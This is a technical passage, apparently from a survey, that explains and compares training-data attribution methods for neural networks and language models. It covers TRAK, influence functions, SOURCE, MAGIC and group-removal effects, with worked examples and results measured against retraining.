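This approximation represents each example by its gradient, and fitting the parameters becomes a logistic regression with gradients as inputs. The problem is then convex, as in the case where Koh and Liang found close agreement between influence functions and retraining.

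The regression still has as many inputs as the network has parameters. TRAK therefore multiplies each gradient by a random matrix to get a much shorter vector $\phi$ with $k$ entries. Random projection roughly preserves dot products, with a typical error of $1/\sqrt{k}$ for gradients of length 1, or about 0.02 for $k = 2{,}048$. At four bytes per number, full GPT-2 gradients for 4,656 passages would take up 2.3 terabytes, while the projections take up 38 megabytes. In tests by Park and colleagues, accuracy rose with $k$ and then fell, possibly because a smaller projection also prevents overfitting.

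With the projected training gradients stacked in a matrix $\Phi$, the score from one model is

$$\tau_i = \phi_{\text{query}}^\top (\Phi^\top \Phi)^{-1} \phi_i \,(1 - p_i)$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability the model assigns to the correct answer on training example $i$, so examples it already gets right with confidence receive little credit. The matrix $(\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1}$ takes the place of the inverse Hessian. The standard leave-one-out approximation for logistic regression also corrects for the removed example's own curvature, which accounts for the difference between 4 and 5 in the one-parameter example. Park and colleagues left this correction out because it did not meaningfully change the LDS.

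Finally, TRAK averages over several models and shrinks all scores toward zero, setting small ones to exactly zero. It uses the amount of shrinkage that gives the highest LDS on the models it has already trained.

### Gradient similarity and TrackStar

The simplest alternative, gradient similarity, leaves out the Hessian and uses $-\nabla m^\top \nabla \ell(z_i)$ as the score. Multiplied by the learning rate, this score is the first-order effect on $m$ of one more gradient step on $z_i$. TracIn sums these products over checkpoints. When $\lambda$ is very large, the damped influence function is approximately proportional to gradient similarity, because $(G+\lambda I)^{-1}$ approaches $I/\lambda$.

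Without a curvature correction, gradient similarity can overstate the influence of examples that mainly affect widely shared parameters. Suppose a model has two parameters. The first affects almost all text and has curvature 100, while the second affects one topic and has curvature 1. The query gradient is (10, 1), training example A has gradient (10, 0), and example B has gradient (0, 5). Ignoring the sign, gradient similarity gives A a score of 100 and B a score of 5. Dividing by the curvature changes these scores to 1 and 5. Removing A would matter less because thousands of other examples also constrain the first parameter. *Steering by Influence* similarly describes the curvature correction as favoring influence specific to a concept over directions that disturb the whole model.

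Park and colleagues ran an ablation of TRAK on CIFAR-2, a two-class subset of CIFAR-10. Removing only $(\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1}$ lowered the LDS from 0.499 to 0.056, while removing only the factor $1 - p_i$ lowered it to 0.391.

TrackStar, which Chang and colleagues built for searching pretraining data, falls between influence functions and TRAK. It rescales each gradient using the Adam optimizer's running averages of squared gradients, projects it to a smaller size, applies an approximate curvature correction, and then scales it to length 1. The last step stops examples with unusually large gradients from appearing at the top for every query, but it also discards information, because removing an example with a larger gradient should have a larger effect.

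### Why averaging over models helps

Averaging scores over several models usually raises the LDS, partly because the reference readouts are themselves averages over seeds. The derivative of an average is the average of the derivatives:

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial w_i}\, \mathbb{E}_s[f(w,s)] = \mathbb{E}_s\!\left[\frac{\partial f(w,s)}{\partial w_i}\right]$$

Here $f(w,s)$ is the readout after training with data weights $w$ and seed $s$. Because the readout depends on the seed, even a perfect derivative for one run is a noisy estimate of the effect on the expected readout. Averaging over runs removes this noise but not errors that all the runs share, such as those from a poor approximation of the curvature.

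TRAK also trains each model in the ensemble on a different random half of the data. If two training examples are interchangeable, some of the models will be trained on only one of them, so the average can reflect an effect that would be hidden in a model trained on both.

On CIFAR-2, TRAK's linear datamodeling score (LDS) was 0.096 with one model and 0.516 with 100. Taking several checkpoints from each training run achieves much of this gain with fewer runs. On CIFAR-10, 100 checkpoints from five runs gave an LDS of 0.329, compared with 0.355 for checkpoints from 100 runs.

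The order of operations also matters. Park and colleagues got 0.499 on CIFAR-2 when they averaged across models after applying the inverse, but only 0.120 when they averaged the similarities between gradients before computing scores.

### Agreement with retraining

Park and colleagues reported the following LDS values, with the number of trained models each method used in parentheses:

| Dataset | TRAK | TracIn | Influence function | Datamodels |
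|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.271 (20) | 0.056 (20) | 0.037 (1) | 0.199 (5,000) |
| QNLI | 0.416 (10) | 0.077 (1) | 0.114 (1) | 0.344 (20,000) |
| ImageNet | 0.188 (100) | 0.008 (1) | 0.037 (20) | 0.145 (30,000) |

Datamodels can outperform TRAK when given more training runs, but this takes far more computation. The influence-function column comes from one implementation that used LiSSA and only the network's last layer, because including more layers made the calculation diverge or run out of memory. TRAK can be derived as an influence function with a Gauss-Newton matrix. When Park and colleagues restricted TRAK to the last layer on QNLI, its LDS with 100 models fell from 0.589 to 0.195, about the same as the 0.19 they report for influence functions on that task. Much of TRAK's advantage therefore comes from using the whole network and averaging over models.

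Quirke and colleagues fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 on WikiText and retrained it 400 times. EK-FAC had an LDS of 0.257 and TrackStar had 0.184, both with a 95% confidence interval of ±0.015. They consider TrackStar's lower score consistent with its compression, which reduced the gradient of each part of the network to 1,024 numbers, while EK-FAC used full gradients. Methods that follow more of the training run scored higher in the same comparison.

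Vary and colleagues also used EK-FAC on GPT-2, and obtained an influence-function score of 0.464 on WikiText-2. The confidence intervals are much too narrow for chance to explain the gap between the scores, but the protocols differ in several ways. Quirke and colleagues took most of their training settings from Ilyas and Engstrom.

| | Quirke and colleagues | Vary and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models behind the EK-FAC scores | 1 | 10 |
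| Retrained readouts | 400 models, fixed-seed training | 400 subsets, five-seed averages |
| Share of data kept | Not stated | Half |
| Queries | 50 | 481 |
| Peak learning rate | 0.0008 | 0.00003 |
| Batch size | 64 | 8 |
| Passes through the data | 4 | 3 |

Averaging the readouts over seeds probably explains only a small part of the gap. At the noise level Vary and colleagues measured on WikiText-2, using one seed per subset instead of five would lower 0.464 to about 0.41. The ten-model ensemble could account for all the rest only if the noise in one model's scores had about twice the variance of the signal. That is possible, but Quirke and colleagues also used a learning rate 27 times higher in their evaluation, which may have moved the model further from the region where a local approximation works. If they removed less than half of the data, that would also have lowered the score. The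 published figures don't separate these causes, so 0.464 is not evidence of a better version of EK-FAC.

Ilyas and Engstrom also ran TRAK and EK-FAC through their fixed-seed test. With a random 1% of the CIFAR-10 data removed, existing methods reached a correlation of 0.25, compared with 0.96 for MAGIC. When they fine-tuned the language model Gemma-2B on roughly 300,000 instruction examples, the existing methods did no better than chance, while MAGIC reached 0.97.

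Part of this gap arises because researchers usually judge TRAK and EK-FAC on a different target, average effects. But MAGIC's results show that the data's effects on the existing models in this comparison were predictable, so noise in the reference can't explain why TRAK and EK-FAC estimated them poorly.

### What a correlation of 0.2 to 0.5 allows

LDS is a correlation across subsets, but it also says something about individual examples. Suppose the true effects $t_i$ add up exactly. For random subsets of a fixed size, the covariance between predicted and actual readouts is then proportional to

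$$\sum_i (\tau_i - \bar\tau)(t_i - \bar t)$$

where $\bar\tau$ and $\bar t$ are averages over the training set. The variances have the same form. Without seed noise, the Pearson correlation across subsets therefore equals the correlation between scores and true effects across training examples. At 0.2 the scores account for 4% of the variance in the true effects, and at 0.5 they account for 25%.

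Correlations of 0.2 to 0.5 between scores and true effects are enough to choose groups worth testing. If scores and effects are jointly normal, the true effects of the top 1% of examples by score average about 0.5 standard deviations above the mean when the correlation is 0.2, and about 1.3 when it is 0.5. Over a group of hundreds of examples, these differences can add up to a large effect. Such scores can also help choose between candidate datasets when a moderate improvement over random selection is worthwhile and retraining on each dataset would take too much compute.

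A correlation of 0.2 to 0.5 between attribution scores and true effects isn't enough to identify the examples responsible for a behavior. In a dataset the size of the career-advice set, the top 1% is 59 examples. If scores and effects are jointly normal, the 59 highest-scoring examples would include about two of the 59 with the largest true effects at a correlation of 0.2, and about eight at 0.5. A random choice of 59 would include fewer than one on average. Real effects often have heavier tails than a normal distribution, so a near-duplicate of the query might be easier to find than these figures suggest.

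Park and colleagues also compared individual scores with datamodel weights on CIFAR-10, counting only training images with nonzero weights. TRAK's scores, computed from 100 models, had a rank correlation of 0.26 with the weights. The correlation was 0.03 for the influence function and zero for TracIn.

A low score is equally weak evidence that an example had no effect. If scores and true effects have a correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation of true effects among examples with an average score is still 87% of that among all examples. An investigator who wants to rule out a dataset as the source of a behavior therefore has to retrain without it.

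## Methods that differentiate through the training run

Influence functions use only the finished model and assume that training reached a minimum. Another approach treats the whole training run as one calculation that starts with the weights on the training examples and ends with the readout. Every step has a derivative, so the chain rule gives the derivative of the readout with respect to each example's weight. This derivative is called a metagradient, and calculating it step by step is called unrolling.

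### The chain rule along the run

Give example $i$ a weight $w_i$, normally 1, that multiplies its gradient in every update:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta_t \sum_{i \in B_t} w_i \nabla \ell(z_i; \theta_t)$$

If $w_i$ rises slightly at step $t$, the parameters after that step shift by $-\eta_t \nabla \ell(z_i;\theta_t)$ per unit of added weight. The next step starts from the shifted parameters, where the gradients are slightly different. To first order, this multiplies the shift by $I - \eta_{t+1} H_{t+1}$, where $H_{t+1}$ is the Hessian of the loss on that step's batch. Every later step multiplies the shift in the same way, so the final effect on the readout $m$ is

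$$-\eta_t\, \nabla m(\theta_T)^\top (I - \eta_{T-1}H_{T-1}) \cdots (I - \eta_{t+1}H_{t+1})\, \nabla \ell(z_i;\theta_t)$$

An example's attribution score is the sum of these terms over all the steps that use it. The sum of the scores in a group $R$ estimates $f(D) - f(D \setminus R)$ for a run with the same seed.

Suppose the model is a single number $\theta$ that starts at 0, with loss $\frac12(\theta - z)^2$ on an example $z$ and a learning rate of 0.5. It trains on example $a = 4$ and then on example $b = 6$, and the readout is the final $\theta$. The first gradient is $0 - 4 = -4$, which moves $\theta$ to 2. The second is $2 - 6 = -4$, which moves $\theta$ to 4.

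Each example moved the parameter by 2. The curvature is 1, so the second step multiplied the earlier shift from $a$ by $1 - 0.5 \times 1 = 0.5$. The score of $a$ is therefore 1, and the score of $b$ is 2.

| Removed | Final $\theta$ | Actual effect | Chain rule | Influence function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| $b$ | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Both | 0 | 4 | 3 | 1 |

The influence function assigns a score of zero to $a$ because the finished model happens to fit it perfectly. The chain rule gives the exact effect of removing either example alone, but it underestimates the effect of removing both, because $b$'s step is no longer there to halve the shift from $a$.

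In practice, the calculation usually runs backward. It starts with the query gradient at the end of training, which is 1 in this example, and multiplies it by 0.5 on the way back past the second step. Multiplying the gradients 1 and 0.5 by each example's push of 2 gives the scores of 2 and 1. One backward pass scores all the training examples, but only for one query.

The backward pass needs the parameters from every step, in reverse order. For GPT-2, that is about half a gigabyte per step. In 2024, the largest use of exact unrolling that Bae and colleagues knew of was on a model with 300,000 parameters.

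### SOURCE: a few segments instead of every step

Bae and colleagues developed SOURCE to avoid storing the whole run. It divides training into a few segments and treats the average gradient and curvature as constant within each. In most experiments, they used three segments and computed the averages from six checkpoints.

Consider a segment of $K$ steps with average learning rate $\bar\eta$, and a direction in parameter space with curvature $\sigma$. A shift that exists when the segment begins has shrunk by the end to a fraction

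$$(1 - \bar\eta\sigma)^K \approx e^{-\bar\eta K \sigma}$$

of its original size. A constant pull of size $g$ during the segment produces a total shift of

$$\bar\eta \sum_{j=0}^{K-1} (1-\bar\eta\sigma)^j\, g \;\approx\; \frac{1 - e^{-\bar\eta K\sigma}}{\sigma}\, g$$

In steeply curved directions, this approaches $g/\sigma$, which is the result of applying the influence function's inverse Hessian. In flat directions, it approaches $\bar\eta K g$, because the parameters only had time to move that far. With a single segment, the result is close to a damped influence function with $\lambda = 1/(\bar\eta K)$.

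With several segments, SOURCE can estimate how much early data still contributes after later training. If $\bar\eta K = 1$ in the later stage, a parameter shift in a direction with curvature 10 shrinks to 0.005% of its size, while one in a direction with curvature 0.01 keeps 99%. Influence functions cannot separate the stages. Bae and colleagues tested this by training image classifiers on one group of datasets and then on another, and attributing the final model's behavior to the first group. SOURCE predicted the results of retraining better than the other methods they tried. It also did best on models trained for only three epochs, where influence functions did worse than TracIn.

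SOURCE takes about six times as much computation as an EK-FAC influence function because it repeats the calculation at six checkpoints. It estimates an average over batch orders, so it doesn't require a record of when each example appeared, but it can't distinguish an early appearance from a late one within a segment. In the GPT-2 comparison by Quirke and colleagues, SOURCE had an LDS of 0.387, compared with 0.257 for EK-FAC. MAGIC, which does not approximate the derivative, scored 0.983.

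### Exact metagradients with MAGIC

MAGIC backpropagates through every step of the training run. Ilyas and Engstrom compute the metagradient with REPLAY, an algorithm that Engstrom and colleagues published in 2025. REPLAY saves a small number of states from the original run and recomputes the others when the backward pass reaches them, which works because training with a fixed seed reproduces the same states. For a run of $T$ steps, the number of saved states is proportional to $\log T$, and recomputing the rest takes about $T \log T$ extra training steps. Bergson, the open-source library by Quirke and colleagues, also offers a version that saves about $\sqrt{T}$ states (on the order of 100 for a 10,000-step run) and needs computation proportional only to $T$.

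In Ilyas and Engstrom's fixed-seed tests, MAGIC achieved correlations of 0.96 on CIFAR-10 and 0.97 on Gemma-2B, and its predicted losses were about the right size without rescaling. A different group obtained a correlation of 0.983 on GPT-2 with its own implementation, which is useful confirmation.

Since the derivative is exact apart from rounding, MAGIC's errors come from treating the readout as a linear function of the data weights. This approximation gets worse as more data is removed, as it did in the two-step example. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reports that the correlation for a CIFAR-10 classifier fell from 0.909 with 1% of the data removed to 0.778 with 5% removed. For a language model fine-tuned on short stories, it was above 0.99 in both cases. The fine-tuning took 256 steps at a very low learning rate, while the classifier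 trained for 2,000 steps from random weights.

MAGIC needs a separate backward pass for each query, which takes 3 to 5 times as much computation as training the model. For a single CIFAR-10 image, this took 15 minutes on one GPU, and TRAK and EK-FAC were 20 to 100 times slower. But the computation TRAK and EK-FAC need hardly grows with the number of queries, while MAGIC's grows in proportion. Attributing 2,000 test images separately with MAGIC would take as much computation as 6,000 to 10,000 training runs.

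### Why training has to be smooth

A derivative is only useful for prediction if it stays roughly the same when the data weights change a little. Doubling a small change in an example's weight should then roughly double the change in the readout. Ilyas and Engstrom call training with this property smooth and note that many standard training procedures lack it.

Smoothness can fail with the Adam optimizer, which divides each update by $\sqrt{v}$, where $v$ is a running average of squared gradients. The derivative of $\sqrt{v}$ is $1/(2\sqrt{v})$, which grows without limit as $v$ approaches zero. The usual remedy is to replace $\sqrt{v}$ with $\sqrt{v + \epsilon}$, whose derivative can't exceed 500 when $\epsilon = 10^{-6}$.

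The constant also changes how the model trains. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) tried several values on small language models learning arithmetic. With $\epsilon = 0$ the scores were not finite, and with $10^{-6}$ they had an LDS of 0.96 over a short stretch of training. With $10^{-4}$ or more, the models did not learn arithmetic, probably because a large constant dominates the divisor and makes the updates too small. For example, a parameter with a typical gradient of $10^{-4}$ would move about a hundred times more slowly with $\epsilon = 10^{-4}$ than with $\epsilon = 0$.

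Ilyas and Engstrom found a simpler workaround. They train normally for a few hundred steps and treat the result as the initial model, so the scores cover only the data that the model sees afterwards. This matters little in fine-tuning, which already starts from a pretrained model, but it leaves out the early part of a run that starts from random weights.

### The wrong optimizer in the formula

Many cheaper methods also follow the training run but assume plain gradient descent (SGD), even when the model was trained with AdamW, the usual optimizer for language models. Deng and colleagues measured the resulting error. They sort errors into three kinds:

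- Config-level errors arise when the formula doesn't match the training procedure.
- Algorithm-level errors come from approximations, such as assuming that effects are linear.
- System-level errors come from rounding and from GPU operations that vary between runs.

The main config-level error was assuming the wrong optimizer. Under SGD, a gradient moves the parameters only in the step that uses it. AdamW moves them along a running average of gradients. With a typical setting, about a tenth of a gradient's effect on that average comes in its own step and the rest comes later. The gradient also changes the running average of squares, which rescales later updates. Deng and colleagues' corrected method, AdamW-influence, tracks an example's effect on the parameters and both running averages. It takes about three times as much memory and computation as the SGD formula.

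They tested both formulas by removing single examples from one update and rerunning the rest of training. The rank correlations between estimated and actual effects were:

| Model trained with AdamW | Learning rate | SGD formula | AdamW-influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small fully connected network, MNIST | $10^{-3}$ | 0.075 | 0.205 |
| | $10^{-5}$ | 0.715 | 0.786 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | $10^{-3}$ | 0.015 | 0.090 |
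| | $10^{-5}$ | 0.526 | 0.791 |
| GPT-2, WikiText-2 | $10^{-4}$ | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| | $10^{-5}$ | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, instruction data | $6 \times 10^{-6}$ | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| | $5 \times 10^{-7}$ | 0.330 | 0.665 |

When they trained the fully connected network with SGD instead, at a learning rate of $10^{-4}$, the SGD formula reached 0.939 and AdamW-influence only 0.447. The gains in the table therefore come from matching the formula to the optimizer.

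Even with the right formula, accuracy depended heavily on the learning rate and on how many steps remained after the removal. Each step adds an error that grows with the learning rate, and the errors accumulate until the end of training. The MNIST runs lasted only 78 steps, yet at a learning rate of $10^{-3}$ the overall correlation for the fully connected network was 0.205. For examples used in the last few steps of the same runs, the ranking within each batch was nearly perfect.

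Deng and colleagues attribute most of the remaining error to the linear approximation. However, AdamW-influence also approximates the Hessian, and for all but the smallest network it uses only some of the parameters. At a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, where the linear approximation should be very good, the correlation was 0.948 for the fully connected network but 0.767 for the convolutional one, where the calculation used three-quarters of the parameters. Deng and colleagues did not test MAGIC, and the low correlations in the table don't show that an exact metagradient would do as badly.

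### MAGIC on models that learn arithmetic

Lee and colleagues tested MAGIC on much longer runs. They trained GPT-2-style models with 86 million and 152 million parameters from scratch on a mixture of web text and synthetic arithmetic. The arithmetic came in four formats, which they call families. Worked examples set out each problem in numbered steps, the same format as the test. Verbal procedures described the steps in English, and code traces showed them as lines of a program. Primitive facts were single operations, such as 88 × 2 = 176.

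The training data included problems that multiply and then add, but none that add and then multiply. The 200 test problems were all of the missing kind, such as (45 + 7) × 3. Models trained without the arithmetic data solved none of them. Lee and colleagues used the loss on the test answers as the readout and computed a score for each 512-token block of training text.

Attribution over the full run failed, and 44.7% of the scores were not finite numbers. The 86-million-parameter model trained for 30,518 steps, and the derivative that MAGIC carries backward grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per step. At 0.5% per step, a number grows by a factor of $10^{38}$, about the limit for 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, in roughly 17,500 steps.

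More precise arithmetic would not have solved the problem. The largest finite score was $5.5 \times 10^{30}$, so the linear prediction was that removing one block would change the loss by that amount. The linear approximation could hold only for extremely small changes in the block's weight.

Lee and colleagues then clipped the derivative, capping its size during the backward pass. This made all the scores finite, but their LDS was only 0.217 with one seed and 0.168 with another. Each figure comes from 12 retraining subsets, and neither differs significantly from zero. Twelve subsets are too few to rule out a moderate correlation, but enough to show that the scores were far less accurate than MAGIC's in fine-tuning.

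### Attribution in short windows

Lee and colleagues had much better results with short windows. A window starts from a saved checkpoint, continues training for 100 steps on new data, and attributes the outcome only to the data in those steps. To test the scores for the 152-million-parameter model, they repeated each window 48 times with a random 1% of the blocks removed. They used eight queries:

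| Point in training | Problems solved at the start, of 200 | Median LDS | Range across queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the skill appears | 0 | 0.991 | 0.980–0.995 |
| As it appears | 17 | 0.863 | 0.777–0.960 |
| As it develops | 89 | 0.992 | 0.983–0.996 |
| Once it is present | 174 | 0.991 | 0.985–0.994 |

A simple comparison of gradients at the starting checkpoint had an LDS of only 0.21 and 0.13 on the two windows where it was tested. It did not predict the retraining results, even though its ranking of arithmetic as helpful and web text as harmful looks sensible. SOURCE exceeded a 24-hour time limit, so it is unclear how well a stronger approximation would have done.

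Attribution was less accurate over longer windows. With batches of 256 blocks, the LDS for the smaller model was between 0.57 and 0.94 over 100 steps, 0.28 over 200 and −0.08 over 400. Smaller batches also seemed to reduce accuracy, with an LDS of 0.08 at 64 blocks per step. However, Lee and colleagues kept the amount of data fixed, so windows with smaller batches also had more steps, and their experiments don't separate the two causes.

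The most important cause of a behavior can also fall outside the window. In another experiment, Lee and colleagues pretrained one small model on code and another on web text, then gave both the same 800 steps of arithmetic training. The model pretrained on code solved 130 problems and the other solved 26. Scores for windows within the arithmetic training had an LDS above 0.99 for both models, but they could not measure the effect of the pretraining data, because that data came before the windows.

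### Block scores do not carry over to other runs

A score that is almost exact for one run may be useless for another. Lee and colleagues ran four windows on identical blocks but changed the batch size, optimizer or damping constant. The rank correlations between the block scores ranged from −0.01 to 0.09. They ranged from 0.00 to 0.08 between runs of the smaller model with different seeds. The top 5% of blocks in two runs overlapped about as much as two random selections would.

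Estimating average effects from such scores would take many runs. Suppose a block's effect is the sum of a part that all runs share and an independent part specific to each run. A correlation of 0.08 between runs then means that the shared part accounts for 8% of the variance. Reaching a correlation of 0.9 with the average effects would require averaging the scores from about 50 runs.

Patterns across whole families were more stable. Lee and colleagues compared each family's share of the most helpful and most harmful 5% of blocks with its share of all blocks. While the larger model was learning the skill, worked examples and primitive facts appeared in both groups about two to three times as often as expected, and web text less than a quarter as often. Patterns were similar with other seeds, batch sizes and optimizers.

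These results show which families contain blocks with large effects, but not whether a family is useful overall. Helpful and harmful blocks were about equally common within each family, and the family averages were small and changed sign between windows.

### Deleting a whole family

To find out which families the model needed, Lee and colleagues deleted each one and retrained. They started from the checkpoint where the larger model solved 17 problems. Each condition removed 3,200 of 25,600 blocks and trained on the rest for eight epochs, with three seeds:

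| Removed | Problems solved, of 200 | Difference from random removal | Over-representation among helpful blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples | 0 | −148 | 2.64 |
| Primitive facts | 126 | −22 | 2.14 |
| Code traces | 139 | −9 | 1.39 |
| Verbal procedures | 143.7 | −4.3 | 1.21 |
| Part of the web text | 163 | +15 | 0.16 |
| Random blocks | 148 | – | – |

Models trained without the worked examples solved no problems, but this may be partly because of the examples' format. The starting checkpoint already solved 17 problems, so these models lost an ability they had, perhaps by forgetting how to respond to the test prompts. Primitive facts provide better evidence that content matters, because they share neither the test's format nor its chains of operations. The gain from removing web text is hard to interpret because the removal also raised the share of arithmetic in the remaining data.

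The four arithmetic families rank in the same order by how over-represented they are among helpful blocks and by how much damage deleting them causes. A random ordering would match one time in 24, and the effects of removing code traces and verbal procedures were not statistically significant. Ranking the families by over-representation among harmful blocks also gives this order, so without the retraining, the scores would have fitted equally well if deleting worked examples had helped the most.

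### Many queries at once

MAGIC's other main limitation is that it handles one query at a time. Chen and colleagues reduce the computation needed for multiple queries by combining their gradients. Because the backward pass is linear, starting it from a weighted sum of several query gradients returns the same weighted sum of their attribution scores. So when the readout is the average loss over 500 prompts, one backward pass gives the scores for the average.

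Separate scores for all 500 prompts would normally require 500 backward passes. Chen and colleagues instead run, say, 50 passes on different weighted sums and approximate each prompt's scores by a combination of the 50 results. To find the combination, they follow each backward pass with a forward pass that calculates how the final parameters would move if the data weights changed in proportion to the measured scores. They then compare this movement with each prompt's gradient to determine how much the prompt's scores have in common with the measured ones.

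They developed two ways of choosing the weighted sums. MAGE minimizes the total squared error in the scores, which favors queries with large scores. On CIFAR-10, the quarter of queries with the largest scores accounted for over 99% of the total squared size. SPELL gives all queries roughly equal importance, so it has a higher average LDS. With 500 queries and 1% of the data removed, the results were:

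| Method | Backward passes | CIFAR-10 | Fine-tuning on short stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPELL | 50 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| SPELL | 100 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| MAGIC | 500 | 0.91 | 0.995 |

Using a fifth of the backward passes therefore lost about half the accuracy. A better choice of weighted sums probably wouldn't help much. Chen and colleagues calculated a near-optimal approximation using the exact scores for all 500 queries, which would not be available in practice. With 50 dimensions, it reached only 0.39 on CIFAR-10 and 0.46 on the language model. The scores apparently vary too much between queries for 50 measurements to capture. Chen and colleagues did not compare SPELL with TRAK or EK-FAC, so it is unclear whether SPELL is the better choice at this level of accuracy.

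### Where near-exact prediction holds

The number of steps alone doesn't determine whether metagradients work:

| Training | Steps | Data removed | LDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model fine-tuned on short stories (Chen and colleagues) | 256 | 5% | 0.996 |
| Image classifier from random weights (Chen and colleagues) | 2,000 | 1% | 0.91 |
| 152-million-parameter language model (Lee and colleagues) | 100 | 1% | 0.86–0.99 |
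| 86-million-parameter language model (Lee and colleagues) | 400 | 1% | −0.08 |

The scores for the image classifier were far more accurate than those for the 400-step window, even though the classifier trained for five times as many steps. The optimizer, learning rate and batch size also differed between these experiments. Starting from a well-trained model probably improves accuracy, but none of the experiments isolates its effect.

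Researchers therefore need to check the scores for each new training setup. A few dozen fixed-seed runs are enough to distinguish an LDS near 1 from one near 0. When the check succeeds, metagradients can predict how a small random removal would have changed a particular fine-tuning run or a short stretch of pretraining. No one has shown this for a full language-model pretraining run. These tests also don't cover deleting every example of one kind.

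## Removing a chosen group instead of a random subset

Someone tracing a behavior to its cause usually wants to remove a chosen group of examples, such as those an attribution method ranks highest or all those of one kind. Lee and colleagues, for example, deleted all the worked arithmetic examples. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) tests only random subsets, so a method can score well and still fail to predict the effect of removing a chosen group.

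Attribution scores that work well for random subsets can fail for a chosen group, partly because random subsets almost never exclude every one of a set of interchangeable examples. Influence functions can also fail because they use the curvature of the loss on the full dataset, as if removing examples left it unchanged. Removing a random half of the data reduces the curvature by about half in every direction, so the real effect is roughly twice the prediction. This factor is similar for every random half, so it doesn't change their ranking. But a group of similar examples may supply most of the curvature in one direction, and removing it can have many times the predicted effect. It can also move the parameters so far that gradients measured at their original values no longer predict the effect well.

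Choosing examples by their scores adds a bias in the opposite direction. Every score contains some error, and the top-ranked examples tend to have positive errors. If errors and true effects are both normal with mean zero and equal variance, the true effects of the top-ranked examples average half their scores. In a random subset, positive and negative errors largely cancel.

### Group effects in logistic regression

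Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, tried to choose groups for which influence functions would be as inaccurate as possible. They trained logistic regression models on five datasets and built 1,700 groups from each, containing between 0.25% and 25% of the training data. Some groups shared a feature value or formed a cluster, and others consisted of examples with large positive or negative influence on one test example. The rank correlation between a group's summed influence and the effect of retraining without that group was still between 0.89 and 0.99.

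The predictions were usually too small, however. Koh and colleagues explain most of the gap by replacing the Hessian of the full data with the Hessian of the data that remains, which gives the one-step Newton approximation:

$$\Delta_{\text{influence}} = H_D^{-1} \sum_{i \in R} \nabla \ell_i, \qquad \Delta_{\text{Newton}} = H_{D \setminus R}^{-1} \sum_{i \in R} \nabla \ell_i$$

Suppose $R$ consists of $k$ copies of one example, and each copy supplies a share $h$ of the curvature in that example's direction. For a linear readout, the Newton estimate is the influence estimate divided by $1 - kh$. The Newton estimate is therefore about 1.1 times the influence estimate when the group supplies 10% of the curvature, and five times when it supplies 80%.

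Influence functions can therefore rank groups wrongly when the shares differ a lot. Koh and colleagues built artificial datasets in which the influence and Newton estimates were poorly correlated or had opposite signs, but they don't settle why the estimates agree much better on real datasets. Pooling groups of very different sizes probably raised the correlations on real datasets, because removing 25% of the data tends to have a larger effect than removing 0.25%.

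They also tested groups that arise naturally. When each group was the work of one crowdworker, the correlation was between 0.77 and 0.86. In another dataset, hand-written rules assigned the labels, and each group was the set of examples labeled by one rule. The correlation there was about 1. The number of examples a rule labeled predicted its influence, but its accuracy did not. Each rule assigned only one of the two labels, so deleting its examples shifted the balance between the classes. The effect of deleting a group can therefore have little to do with what its examples contain. A control that removes random examples of the same class would help separate the effect of content from the effect of class balance.

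Logistic regression has a convex loss, so retraining always ends at the same minimum. These correlations are therefore an optimistic guide to how well influence functions can predict the effect of removing a group from a deep network's training data.

### The highest scores may not identify the most influential group

*Most Influential Subset Selection* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) studies how to find the $k$ examples whose removal would change a readout the most. Trying every set of $k$ examples takes too long, so the usual shortcut is to score each example and take the top $k$. The paper proves that this shortcut can miss the most influential set even in linear regression, and even when every individual score is exact.

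For example, we can fit a line through the origin, $y = \theta x$, to ten points: two at $(4, -1)$, two at $(1, -8)$ and six at $(1, 4)$. The least-squares slope is $\sum xy / \sum x^2 = 0/40 = 0$. We want to find the two points whose removal raises the slope most.

| Removed | Influence estimate | Actual rise in slope |
|---|---|---|
| One point at (4, −1) | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| One point at (1, −8) | 0.20 | 0.21 |
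| Both points at (1, −8) | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| One of each | 0.30 | 0.52 |
| Both points at (4, −1) | 0.20 | 1.00 |

The two points at $(1, -8)$ have the largest individual effects, but removing both raises the slope by only 0.42. Removing the two points at $(4, -1)$ raises it by 1. These two points contribute 32 of the 40 in $\sum x^2$, so the slope stays near zero if only one of them is removed. Hu and colleagues call this amplification. They also describe cancellation, in which two examples each raise the readout when removed alone, but removing both raises it less than removing only the one with the larger effect.

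An adaptive method removes the top-scoring example, refits the model, scores the remaining examples again and repeats. In the example above, it first removes a point at $(1, -8)$ and then one at $(4, -1)$, for a rise of 0.52. That is better than 0.42, but the method cannot undo its wrong first choice. Hu and colleagues found that the adaptive method beat the one-pass ranking in linear regression, logistic regression and a small neural network. Its drawback is that it has to refit the model after each removal, which for a neural network means new training runs.

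A related failure occurs when scores determine which data to keep. In *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026), small networks trained on the MNIST images with the best influence scores had a higher test loss than networks trained on the same number of random images, because the selected subsets left out some digits entirely.

### Removing examples until a prediction flips

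The top-ranked group may not be the most influential one, but retraining without it still measures its effect. One early version of this test measures how many training examples an experimenter must remove to change a model's prediction. Yang, Jain and Wallace (2023), in *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed*, used influence functions to search for such sets of examples for simple convex text classifiers, and often found small ones.

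Ilyas and colleagues had already run the test on neural networks, using 300 CIFAR-10 test images. For each image, they removed the 10, 20, 40 or more training images with the largest datamodel weights and trained several models without them. From the results, they estimated how many removals would push the average margin below zero, meaning the image would be misclassified, and added 20% as a precaution. By this estimate, removing 250 or fewer of the 50,000 training images was enough for about half of the test images, and removing fewer than 40 was enough for a fifth. Further retraining confirmed the misclassification for over 90% of the images. With the best alternative to datamodels, getting a fifth of the test images misclassified took more than 600 removals per image.

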